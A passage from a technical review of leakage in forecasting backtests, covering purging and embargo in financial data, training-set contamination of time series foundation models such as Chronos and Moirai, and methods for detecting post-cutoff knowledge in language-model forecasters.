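| Momentum (fixed rule) | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 |
| Transformer (neural network) | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 |

A researcher who saw a Sharpe ratio of 20 would look for a mistake, but smaller leaks are harder to notice. The Transformer's gain of 0.38 from scaling made a losing strategy appear profitable, though the gain was much smaller at the 20-day horizon and in the Chinese market.

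A leak's size depends on how much it reveals about the outcome. An input that reaches three days ahead contains much of the five-day return that the model forecasts. The mean and standard deviation of a long sample are only two numbers per input, and they may barely change when the test years are included. Scaling barely affects decision trees, because they split each input at a threshold that moves with the scale. Zhang and colleagues also let their models use correlations between stocks measured over about six months on either side of the date. This added only 0.10 on average for the four more complex models in the American data.

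Scaling can matter much more if a series changes level. Suppose a utility's demand ranges from 80 to 120 megawatts in the training years and reaches 150 after a factory opens. If the forecaster scales the training range to run from 0 to 1, the new peak becomes 1.75, which is above every value in the training data. If the forecaster scales the full record instead, the new peak becomes 1 and the old one about 0.57. A neural network whose output cannot exceed 1 could forecast the new peak only with full-record scaling. The backtest would then understate the error caused by the regime change.

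### Targets that overlap the split

Leakage can also come through the targets a model trains on. If each row's target is the return over the next 20 trading days, the target in the last training row is not known until well into the test period. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting application, explains that with a horizon of $h$ periods, these targets reach up to $h-1$ periods past the first test origin. Removing the last $h-1$ training rows, which is called purging, solves the problem. The application does not purge automatically, so users have to know to ask for it.

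Purging is also necessary after the scored block if the model trains on later data, as in blocked cross-validation, because rows just after the block can have targets that share days with the scored targets. An embargo then removes more rows, because their inputs still contain returns from the scored period. The table gives an example for American stocks in 2025, with a 20-day target and a 20-day average of past returns as the input. The forecaster scores the 20 rows dated March 31 to April 28. The market was closed for holidays on April 18, May 26 and June 19.

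| Rows dated | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 3 | Fit | The last target ends on March 31, the first scored date |
| March 4 to 28 (19 rows) | Purge | Targets end between April 1 and April 28 |
| March 31 to April 28 (20 rows) | Score | The last target ends on May 27 |
| April 29 to May 23 (19 rows) | Purge | Targets share days with the scored targets |
| May 27 to June 24 (20 rows) | Embargo | Inputs include returns from the scored targets |
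| From June 25 | Fit | Neither inputs nor targets overlap the scored targets |

A rolling-origin backtest never trains on rows from after the test period, so it needs only the first purge, repeated at each origin. Leaving 19 rows unpurged in a training set of 2,500 probably makes little difference, unless the model gives the latest data extra weight.

The scheme in the table removes 58 rows to score 20, so it is practical only with longer blocks. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) sets both the purge and the embargo to 21 days, about one month of trading. Li suggests a gap based on the data, equal to the target's horizon plus two to three times the half-life of the dependence in the inputs or errors. With a 20-day target and a half-life of five days, the gap would be 30 to 35 days.

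### Could this number have been computed at the origin?

A forecaster can catch all these leaks by checking whether each number that goes into a forecast could have been computed at the origin from the data available then. The centered average $s_t$ fails this test, and $s_{t-1}$ passes. The test applies to scaling constants, training targets and tuned settings as well as to inputs. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) states it as a formal condition that the outcome must not enter the inputs, the scaling, the decomposition or the choice of model.

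A program can run much of this test. It cuts off the series at an origin, recomputes every input and compares the results with the inputs in the backtest. It can also change the data after the origin and check whether anything else changes. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a ridge regression, the output changed substantially for the model whose inputs used later data and stayed the same for the clean model.

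Neither check detects a leak in the choice of test questions. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of next-day price direction, optionally scores only days when the price moved by at least a set amount, up to 1%. A trader could not know in advance which days would qualify, so the paper treats the subset as an offline benchmark rather than a trading rule. Cutting off the record also misses figures that a statistical agency revised after the origin, because the old dates now carry the new values. It also doesn't help with a model pretrained on other people's data, unless the forecaster knows when those data end.

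## Time series foundation models tested on data they may have seen

A time series foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once, on a huge collection of series from many fields, and then release for general use. To forecast a new series, the user enters its recent values and the network predicts the next ones, without first being fitted to that series. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's Chronos, for example, converts the values of a series into discrete symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next token much as a language model does with text. Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai are two other well-known models.

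The backtests described so far use a cutoff date to separate the data for fitting from the data for scoring. With a pretrained model, the cutoff limits only the values the user feeds in. If a researcher tests a model released in 2024 on forecasts from a 2015 origin, the input ends in 2015, but the model's parameters come from a training corpus that may run to 2023 and contain the outcomes. Moving the origin doesn't help, because the parameters stay the same.

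### How test data get into the training corpus

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Direct leakage occurs when the training corpus contains the test series itself, and indirect leakage occurs when it contains a correlated series that covers the same dates. For instance, a model trained on the German DAX index through 2020 has processed the pandemic crash and may recognize its beginning when tested on the American S&P 500.

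Direct leakage is hard to avoid because developers take their training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Two teams trained their models on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that served as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Any comparison on that dataset favors the models trained on it.

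Datasets also change names and forms as they move between archives. The same electricity records appear as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in another. The Chronos corpus includes five-minute and hourly solar power data from every American state, and a popular benchmark tests models on the Alabama data, averaged over ten minutes, an hour, a day or a week. Meyer and colleagues argue that versions of one series at different frequencies should count as dependent, but many developers treat them as separate.

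Testing only on the few clean datasets creates a selection problem. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Roque and others in which choosing four test sets was enough to make any one of 46% of the models look best.

### Moirai with and without the leaked data

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, measured the effect of direct leakage by comparing versions of the Moirai model trained on two different corpora. The original corpus overlapped with their benchmark, also called GIFT-Eval, on nine combinations of dataset and frequency. The second corpus, which comes with the benchmark, has about 230 billion values and doesn't overlap with its 23 test datasets. The table shows the results of the largest version of Moirai on four of the nine combinations. Each figure is the model's percentage error divided by that of a seasonal naïve forecast, which repeats the last season, so 1 means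 no improvement on that forecast.

| Dataset | Short horizon: leaked / clean | Medium: leaked / clean | Long: leaked / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 1.18 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
| Taxi data, every 15 minutes | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 2.14 / 2.24 |
| M_DENSE, daily | 0.67 / 0.63 | – | – |

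Meyer and colleagues found that, averaged over the three sizes of Moirai, the leaked version's error ratio was lower by 0.08 at short horizons, 0.15 at medium ones and 0.29 at long ones. The reduction averaged 0.04 for the small model and 0.34 for the large one, which they take as a sign that larger models benefit more from leakage.

These averages cover only four of the nine combinations. On the other five, which have only a short horizon, the leaked version had no advantage on average, and on the daily M_DENSE data it was worse at all three sizes. Over all nine combinations, the short-horizon gain falls from 0.08 to about 0.03. The long-horizon average depends heavily on the large clean model's error of 1.69 on hourly M_DENSE. The small and medium-sized clean models had errors of 0.91 and 0.61 there, so the large one may have trained badly. The published results also seem to contain a copying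 error, since the medium- and long-horizon figures for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to the short- and medium-horizon figures for hourly M_DENSE. Excluding the suspect figures changes the averages only slightly.

The five-minute Seattle data are the best evidence of a real effect, because both larger versions of Moirai improved at every horizon. But the two training corpora differed in more than the leaked series, so the leak may not explain all of the improvement.

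### Learning a crash from other markets

As an example of indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. The model had to forecast metro ridership without having trained on it. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those series continued through the test period. Nearly all the training series moved closely with the metro, so this is close to the worst case for indirect leakage.

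Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the effect persists in a more mixed corpus. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most foundation models, on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. The indices ended in December 2019 in the clean version of the corpus and in December 2020 in the leaked version. The models trained on each version then forecast the S&P 500, which was in neither corpus, through 2020.

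Up to May 1, the clean version had an average error of about 217 index points, and the leaked version's was 12% lower, at about 190. The leaked version did better in eight of ten training runs with different random starting points. After May 1, the average errors were almost identical, at 108.3 and 108.7. The leaked values made up less than 1% of the training data, but they still lowered the error around the crash.

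The ten runs show how much results vary with the randomness of training, but they all cover one crash. The clean version's stock data began in 2015, so it had never trained on a fall as steep as the one in 2020. Some of the leaked version's advantage may have come from training on a severe crash, not on this one in particular. A forecaster could have legitimately gained that part of the advantage by including data from 2008.

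### Rain gauges inside and outside the corpus

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) looked for direct leakage in Chronos, a released model, without retraining it. The developers of Chronos published its training files, which include daily rainfall from some American gauges but do not list others in the same national network. Yang and colleagues took 300 stretches of 576 days from the listed gauges and 300 from the unlisted ones, all from 2010 to 2014, and had Chronos forecast the last 64 days of each stretch from the first 512. They checked the stretches from listed gauges against the training files day by day, and 299 of the 300 matched exactly.

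The usual error measures were useless for this test. About 73% of the days were dry, so the model's median forecast was zero on most days. The absolute errors of the smallest and the larger versions of Chronos were identical on more than 97% of the stretches. Yang and colleagues therefore used token cross-entropy, the quantity that Chronos minimizes in training,

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{65} \ln p_i,$$

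where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token that actually occurred. There is one token for each of the 64 days and one that marks the end. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. The columns of the table are four versions of Chronos, labeled by their number of parameters.

| Gauges | Period | 20 million | 46 million | 201 million | 709 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
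| In the corpus | 2010–2014 | 141.44 | 139.69 | 133.34 | 130.73 |
| Not in the corpus | 2010–2014 | 136.92 | 134.65 | 128.68 | 126.34 |
| Not in the corpus | From June 2024 | 126.70 | 124.43 | 119.07 | 116.65 |

The first row is higher than the second for every version, whereas it would be lower if training on a gauge's record made it easier to forecast. This suggests that the gauges in the corpus are harder to forecast for some other reason. Yang and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression that includes a measure of difficulty calculated from the rainfall alone. For the version with 46 million parameters, the adjusted gap was 3.15 nats, with the gauges in the corpus still harder to forecast. The 95% confidence interval ran from −6.46 to 12.89, where negative values would indicate an advantage from leakage. The largest such advantage within this interval is 6.46 nats, or 4.8% of 134.65.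 Spread over 65 tokens, that would mean giving about 10% more probability to each value that occurred.

The same limit for the four versions lay between 4.8% and 5.2%, or between 5.2% and 5.7% if the calculation allows for neighboring gauges recording the same storms. As a check, the team scored five models from three other families, whose published corpora do not list the gauges. These models also did worse on the first group, by a similar amount. Comparing them with Chronos gave a limit of 5.8% without the difficulty adjustment.

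The study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more. The upper limit on a gap from leakage is lower than that, because the estimated gap was in the opposite direction from what leakage would produce. This limit assumes that the regression captures every relevant difference between the two groups.

The last row of the table shows why the researchers did not simply compare old data with new. Chronos cannot have been trained on rainfall from after its release, yet it forecast that rainfall best. The newer stretches were about 10 nats easier than those from the same pool of gauges in 2010–2014, about twice the gap the team was trying to measure. Simple rainfall statistics were also enough to distinguish the two periods without a model. In a comparison of old data with new, this shift could have hidden a real leak.

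### How often a model has to see a series

Yang and colleagues also put leaks into training data on purpose. They built a corpus of 8,000 rainfall stretches, added 180 others between 1 and 32 times each, and continued training released models on it for ten passes, so each added stretch appeared in training between 10 and 320 times. The copies were exact, nearly exact (correlation of 0.99 with the original), or blends of the original with another stretch. A leak counted as detectable if the model's fit to the copied stretches improved clearly more than its fit to 400 stretches it never trained on.

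The effect of exact copies became detectable after 20 exposures in the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos, where the advantage rose from 2.2% of cross-entropy at 10 exposures to 17.0% at 20. The 709-million-parameter version needed 8 to 10 exposures, TimesFM needed 9 or 10, and Lag-Llama, another foundation model, needed 80. The small version of Moirai showed no effect even after 320. TimesFM was the only family that clearly responded to near-copies and blends, from about 16 to 40 exposures, so indirect leakage could matter for it even if the test series never entered the corpus.

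The team estimated from the published description of Chronos's training that each day of a gauge's record appeared about 1.2 times on its own and about 6 times inside blends. The model almost never received a whole 576-day stretch in the form used for the test, which may explain why the gauges in the corpus had no visible advantage. Memorization was also easier in the experiment than in ordinary training, because the copies made up 19% of the corpus and the models trained on them last.

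### Why the estimates differ

The rain-gauge study measured how much Chronos gained from having a gauge's own record in its training corpus. The comparison gauges were not in the corpus, but half of them lay within 39 kilometers of one that was. The corpus also contained a reconstruction of the world's weather on the same days. This indirect leakage helped the forecasts for both groups of gauges, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. The Madrid and stock-market experiments measured indirect leakage, on series that share large common shocks.

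Chronos also processed each day of rainfall only about once, while Meyer and colleagues tried 2 to 20 passes through the data when tuning their small transformer. In language models, though, even one copy of a test set in the training data measurably lowers the error on it.

The findings on Moirai are harder to reconcile. The planted copies had no effect, but the original version beat the retrained one on the Seattle data. Model size may be one reason. Yang and colleagues could plant copies only in the small version because the large one did not train stably, and in GIFT-Eval the small version gained little from leakage.

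Another reason may be which data leaked. Meyer and colleagues describe it as 0.1% of the evaluation data, but Yang and colleagues describe it as the benchmark's training splits, the earlier parts of the series. If the second description is right, the Moirai model trained on the leaked data had learned the patterns of Seattle's traffic without training on the outcomes it had to forecast. An ordinary forecaster is also fitted to the earlier part of a series, but Moirai's score would no longer show how well it forecasts a series that is new to it.

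### Testing on data from after training

Some benchmark designers try to keep test data out of training. GIFT-Eval offers developers a clean corpus without its test data, but using it is voluntary and limits what they can train on, and the test data could still enter a later model's corpus. *Fidel-TS* (2025) collects new data from sources that require a login, though this data could also reach a training corpus eventually.

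Others try to detect leakage afterwards. *TSFMAudit* (2026) describes an audit that briefly trains a model on a dataset and infers from how it adapts whether the dataset was in its training corpus. On 50 datasets collected after the release of the six audited models, the audit correctly reported no leakage in 97.3% of cases. That result measures only false alarms, not how often the audit would catch a real leak.

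Meyer and colleagues instead propose testing only on values dated after the last training date of every model in the comparison. This blocks both kinds of leakage, because no training corpus extends into the test period. But the test period is short, and adding a newer model makes it shorter.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, built the TimesX benchmark on this principle. It has 190 series of search activity, commodity prices and exchange rates, and an automated pipeline can extend it as new models appear. After June 2024, errors on 120 search series rose by less than 2% for the time series models TimesFM and Moirai, but by 12% and 15% for two language models whose knowledge ended that month. According to their documentation, neither time series model had trained on data from either period, so their steady errors suggest that the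 later period was not much harder to forecast.

Live benchmarks go further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for 186 electricity series from Europe and the United States, closes each round before the next value arrives, which leaves forecasters between 15 minutes and an hour to submit. It also stores every version of the data, so researchers can reconstruct what was known when a forecast was made, even if the figures were revised later.

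Its published results for 2025 are still a backtest, in which each foundation model was included only after its release date. Foundation models held all the top positions, with Chronos-2 first. Its rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, was 1289, against 922 for the seasonal naïve forecast. The leading models' margins of error overlapped, so their order is uncertain.

Testing a model on data from after its release rules out training on the outcomes, but a researcher who makes the forecasts once the outcomes are known could still choose settings that happen to suit those outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, notes that its main test was run this way. The study therefore also keeps a log of forecasts issued a few hours after each midnight origin, when most of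 the 96 hours being forecast are still ahead.

Early results from fresh data mostly favor the foundation models over simple statistical methods. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tracks activity on 400 GitHub software projects, including new issues and code changes. In a snapshot up to February 12, 2026, foundation models took the top four places among eleven methods, but the daily series had at most a few weeks of scored forecasts. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) reports a similar advantage on the ten datasets in its live snapshot. However, *Fidel-TS* found that zero-shot models were competitive with specialized models trained on each dataset only at short horizons and fell well behind at longer ones.

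Data recorded after a model's release can still resemble its training data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained models only on data from after their release. The models gained most on Wikipedia page views, and the largest gain came from the model pretrained largely on older Wikipedia page views. Yang and colleagues note that pretraining is meant to teach a model a field's patterns, so it is debatable whether this counts as leakage. Still, a hospital forecasting admissions would learn little from a model's score on Wikipedia traffic, however recent the test data are.

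## Language models asked to forecast events already past

Large language models can forecast events that no series of numbers describes, such as whether a government will fall or a company will go public. To backtest one, researchers take a question whose answer is already on record and choose an as-of date as the forecast origin. They give the model the question, often with articles from a search limited to pages from before that date, and ask for a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(P-Y)^2$, where $P$ is the probability and $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

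A backtest gives a result immediately, whereas waiting for new events can take months or years. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the as-of date often reaches the model.

### How the answer reaches the model

The most obvious source of leakage is the training text, as with numerical foundation models. Researchers therefore prefer questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the last date its training text is supposed to cover. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and the date may not cover later training on user feedback. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a documented cutoff of October 2023 when the American and Chinese presidents had met in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its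 cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may not have been a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. Questions that resolved after the model's release date are a safer choice than those that resolved after its cutoff.

Telling the model to ignore what happened after the as-of date does not solve the problem. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* that this is because models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

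Searches limited by date can also leak later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article may sit beside a sidebar of current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, probably because today's search engine reflects what people looked for after the pandemic began. A filter can remove pages that mention later events, but correcting the ranking would require a simple word-matching search or a ranking model from before the as-of date.

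The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if neither the model nor its search results contain leaked information. Suppose forecasters in 2023 asked 100 questions about whether various events would happen before 2036. By January 2024, five of the events have happened, and those questions have resolved as "yes". The other 95 are still open, so a backtest run then cannot include them. A model that knows it is in a backtest could therefore infer that every answer is "yes".

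Paleka and colleagues found questions in published datasets whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they had already resolved. A dataset by Halawi and others, which covers questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, asks whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset concerns events that resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and others, with questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by then. If a model exploited this fully and its Brier score on that 10% fell from 0.25 to zero, its average score would fall by 0.025. The remedy is to keep only questions for which the researcher could have verified every possible answer by the time of the backtest.

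Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and others asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the detail gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions like these, without any articles to read. It correctly answered up to 80% of later four-option questions from the same dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

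### Why the cutoff check fails

Auditors usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier ones, they suspect memorization. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison on questions that should have been free of leakage. They collected 1,646 resolved questions from prediction platforms, each with a crowd forecast recorded before the outcome. For each of five flagship models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff and split them at the median date. They then compared how much the model's Brier score improved on the crowd's in the early and late halves.

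Four of the five models did significantly better on the early half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The likely cause is that legitimately acquired knowledge becomes outdated, though an auditor would take the gap as a sign of leakage. Training text that ends in December 2025 contains recent news relevant to a question that resolves in January. By June that news is half a year old, while the crowd has kept up with events. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

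The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on that period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of a gap therefore depended on how much time the test covered. The documented cutoffs could still be wrong, because the shared period began 17 months after GPT-5's cutoff. Training text from a few months past that cutoff could have widened GPT-5's gap in the full test without affecting its gap in the shared period.

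Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone cannot separate leakage from recency. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without leakage, its score on the earlier questions might have been 0.20, in which case leakage hid 0.05 of the error. It might also have been 0.15, with no leakage, because the model had fresher knowledge of that period. Or it might have been 0.25, with leakage hiding 0.10, if the earlier questions were harder. All three explanations fit the same data, and adding questions would make the 0.15 more precise without showing which explanation is right.

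If $m$ is the average measured Brier score before the cutoff, the inflation can be anywhere from zero to $1-m$, which is 0.85 in the example. The upper limit is extreme because it assumes that, without leakage, the model would have been confidently wrong every time. Even if an auditor assumes that the model would have done no worse than always answering 50%, the range is still zero to 0.10. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is clean, because the model might have done worse on the earlier questions without leakage.

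### How much a partial leak is worth

A model need not have memorized an answer to benefit from a leak. Its training text may contain only hints, such as later articles that take the outcome for granted. Zhang and Stadie describe the resulting forecast as a blend of the honest forecast $P_{\text{hon}}$ and the outcome $Y$:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y.$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0, for no leak, to 1, for a fully memorized answer. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives

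$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y).$$

The leak therefore shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$. If $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}}-Y)^2$ is the honest Brier score, the measured score is $(1-w)^2 b_0$, and the inflation is the difference between the two:

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose the honest forecast was 20% and the event happened, so the Brier score without leakage is $b_0 = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the model puts weight $w = 0.5$ on the memorized outcome, the forecast rises to 60% and the score falls to 0.16. This inflation of 0.48 is 75% of what full memorization would give, matching the general share $w(2 - w)$. With $w = 0.3$, the forecast is 44%, the score is 0.314 and the inflation is 51% of the maximum. Weak leaks have a large effect because the Brier score squares the error, so the first steps toward the true outcome reduce the score most.

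The other factor, $b_0$, makes inflation largest on surprising outcomes. If the forecast without the leak had been 90%, $b_0$ would have been 0.01, and a leak with $w = 0.5$ would have improved the score by only 0.0075. A few questions with surprising outcomes can account for most of the inflation, so the share of questions that leaked is a poor measure of its size. The formula does not cover leaks that mislead the model, such as an early report that turned out to be wrong.

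### Two outside references

Measuring the leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff date. Accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should change gradually over time, but memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there measures the leakage just before it. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the documented cutoff is correct and that the questions do not change abruptly on that date.

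The jump at the cutoff can also understate the leak. Reports about events in the last weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training text, and some events just after it were practically decided beforehand, such as an election with lopsided polls. Estimating leakage further back requires extending the trend from after the cutoff into the period before it, and the result depends heavily on the curve chosen. On programming problems, Zhang and Stadie's corrections to one GPT-4o version's success rate ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points.

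The other option is to use a control model that cannot have trained on any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the control's rises from 0.21 to 0.23 on the same questions. The control's rise of 0.02 estimates how much the audited model's score would have risen without leakage. The remaining 0.03 is the inflation from leakage, so the corrected score for the earlier period is 0.18. This difference-in-differences estimate covers the whole period before the cutoff, not only the part near it.

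The control may be less accurate overall, but its accuracy without leakage must change over time by the same amount as the audited model's. This is hard to achieve because a clean control usually has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is already old when the test period begins. If its accuracy barely changes with the questions' dates, the method attributes too much of the audited model's change to leakage. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose cutoff was in 2021, as the control, the leakage estimate for the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

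### Leaks planted on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leaks of known size. They further trained two copies of an open base model on the same 95 million tokens of text. Both copies received news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before a made-up cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's omitted them but kept the same source, topic and length. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

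Inflation rose with the number of documents, from practically zero with none to about 0.01 with one, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, as expected from the formula. However, the formula overestimated inflation on the hardest questions, where $w$ was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier ones.

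The cutoff method found a jump in error of 0.052 at the right date for the leaky copy, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy. A false cutoff 120 days earlier gave −0.014. However, a direct comparison of the two copies showed that the average inflation per question was only 0.024. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaky copy had become more inclined to answer "no" to everything. That did little harm before the cutoff, where the correct answer was "yes" for fewer than one question in five, but it raised the error after the cutoff, where more than a third were "yes", and so enlarged the jump. A jump in a real model can therefore show that there is a leak while overstating how much it improved the earlier scores.

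### Results for released models

Nobody outside the companies knows how much leaked into released models. Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in the scores of four models at their documented cutoffs, using two models with January 2026 cutoffs for comparison. The comparison models may have memorized some of the outcomes, but their scores should not jump at the dates tested. The last row of the table is a separate test of GPT-5.5 against forecasts that two older OpenAI models submitted before the events happened. A positive jump suggests leakage, and the last column shows the smallest jump that the test would detect 80% of the time.

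| Model and cutoff | Compared with | Jump | 95% interval | Detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, March 2025 | Two later models | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6, April 2025 | Two later models | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4, August 2025 | Two later models | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5, December 2025 | Two later models | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
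| GPT-5.5, December 2025 | Archived forecasts | 0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 | – |

None of the first four jumps is significant, but the tests were weak. The planted leak caused a jump of 0.052, and the first three tests would have missed a jump that size more often than not. The archived forecasts are a better reference for GPT-5.5 because they cannot contain leaked outcomes. The jump of 0.078 is also larger than the largest that Zhang and Stadie found at dates without a cutoff, 0.048. But it rests on 60 questions from before the cutoff and, as in the planted test, may overstate the inflation in the earlier scores.

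Zhang and Stadie also used GPT-5 as a clean control for five other models, comparing questions from before and after July 2025. All five did better on the earlier questions, by 0.006 to 0.060. After correction against GPT-5, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly above zero. The test could detect only leakage that differed between the two periods. For Qwen3.5, whose developers give only a year for the cutoff, leakage may have been equal in both.

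Programming problems with known contest dates gave clearer results. GPT-4o's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than the comparison models' rate at GPT-4o's cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its own cutoff. Neither had a significant jump at any other date tested.

### Questions without answers yet

As with numerical models, live benchmarks avoid these leaks, which matters most when the differences between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two sets of already resolved questions, against 0.111 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Leakage affected 1.65% of the system's search results. If those results had fully revealed the answers to 1% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have averaged 0.30 on them, that alone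 would account for its lead of 0.003. Its live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

ForecastBench, the best-known live benchmark, regularly issues new questions. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to time series, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, and its market questions come from prediction platforms. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts. In the benchmark's first comparison with people, on 200 questions in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median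 on market questions.

The superforecasters' scores still date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates them for comparison with newer systems. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against a fixed snapshot, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome.

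Metaculus runs a live tournament in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. It is less clear how well they do on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

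A live benchmark can still reward copying. Questions on prediction platforms come with a market price, which a system can find or receive as an input and repeat. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons, not even the superforecaster median or Cassi's system, which came closest. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and scoring only how much it improves on that price.

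Luck also affects the ranking, because many questions from the same period depend on the same few events. Suppose that each of several hundred questions has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if one party wins an election and a one-third chance if the other wins, and that the parties are evenly matched. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who bets on the first party answers 67% to every question, and scores about 0.22 if that party wins and 0.33 if it loses. The second forecaster is worse on average, at 0.28, but beats the honest one half the time. If a third forecaster bets on the other party, one of the two who bet will almost certainly rank first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that a single election cannot decide the result in all of them.

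## Trading strategies chosen by backtest

Even a backtest that hides all later data from the model can be too optimistic if the forecaster tries many models and reports only the best one. The problem is severe in finance, where real patterns are weak and a computer can test millions of trading rules on the same few decades of prices.

### The best of twenty equal models

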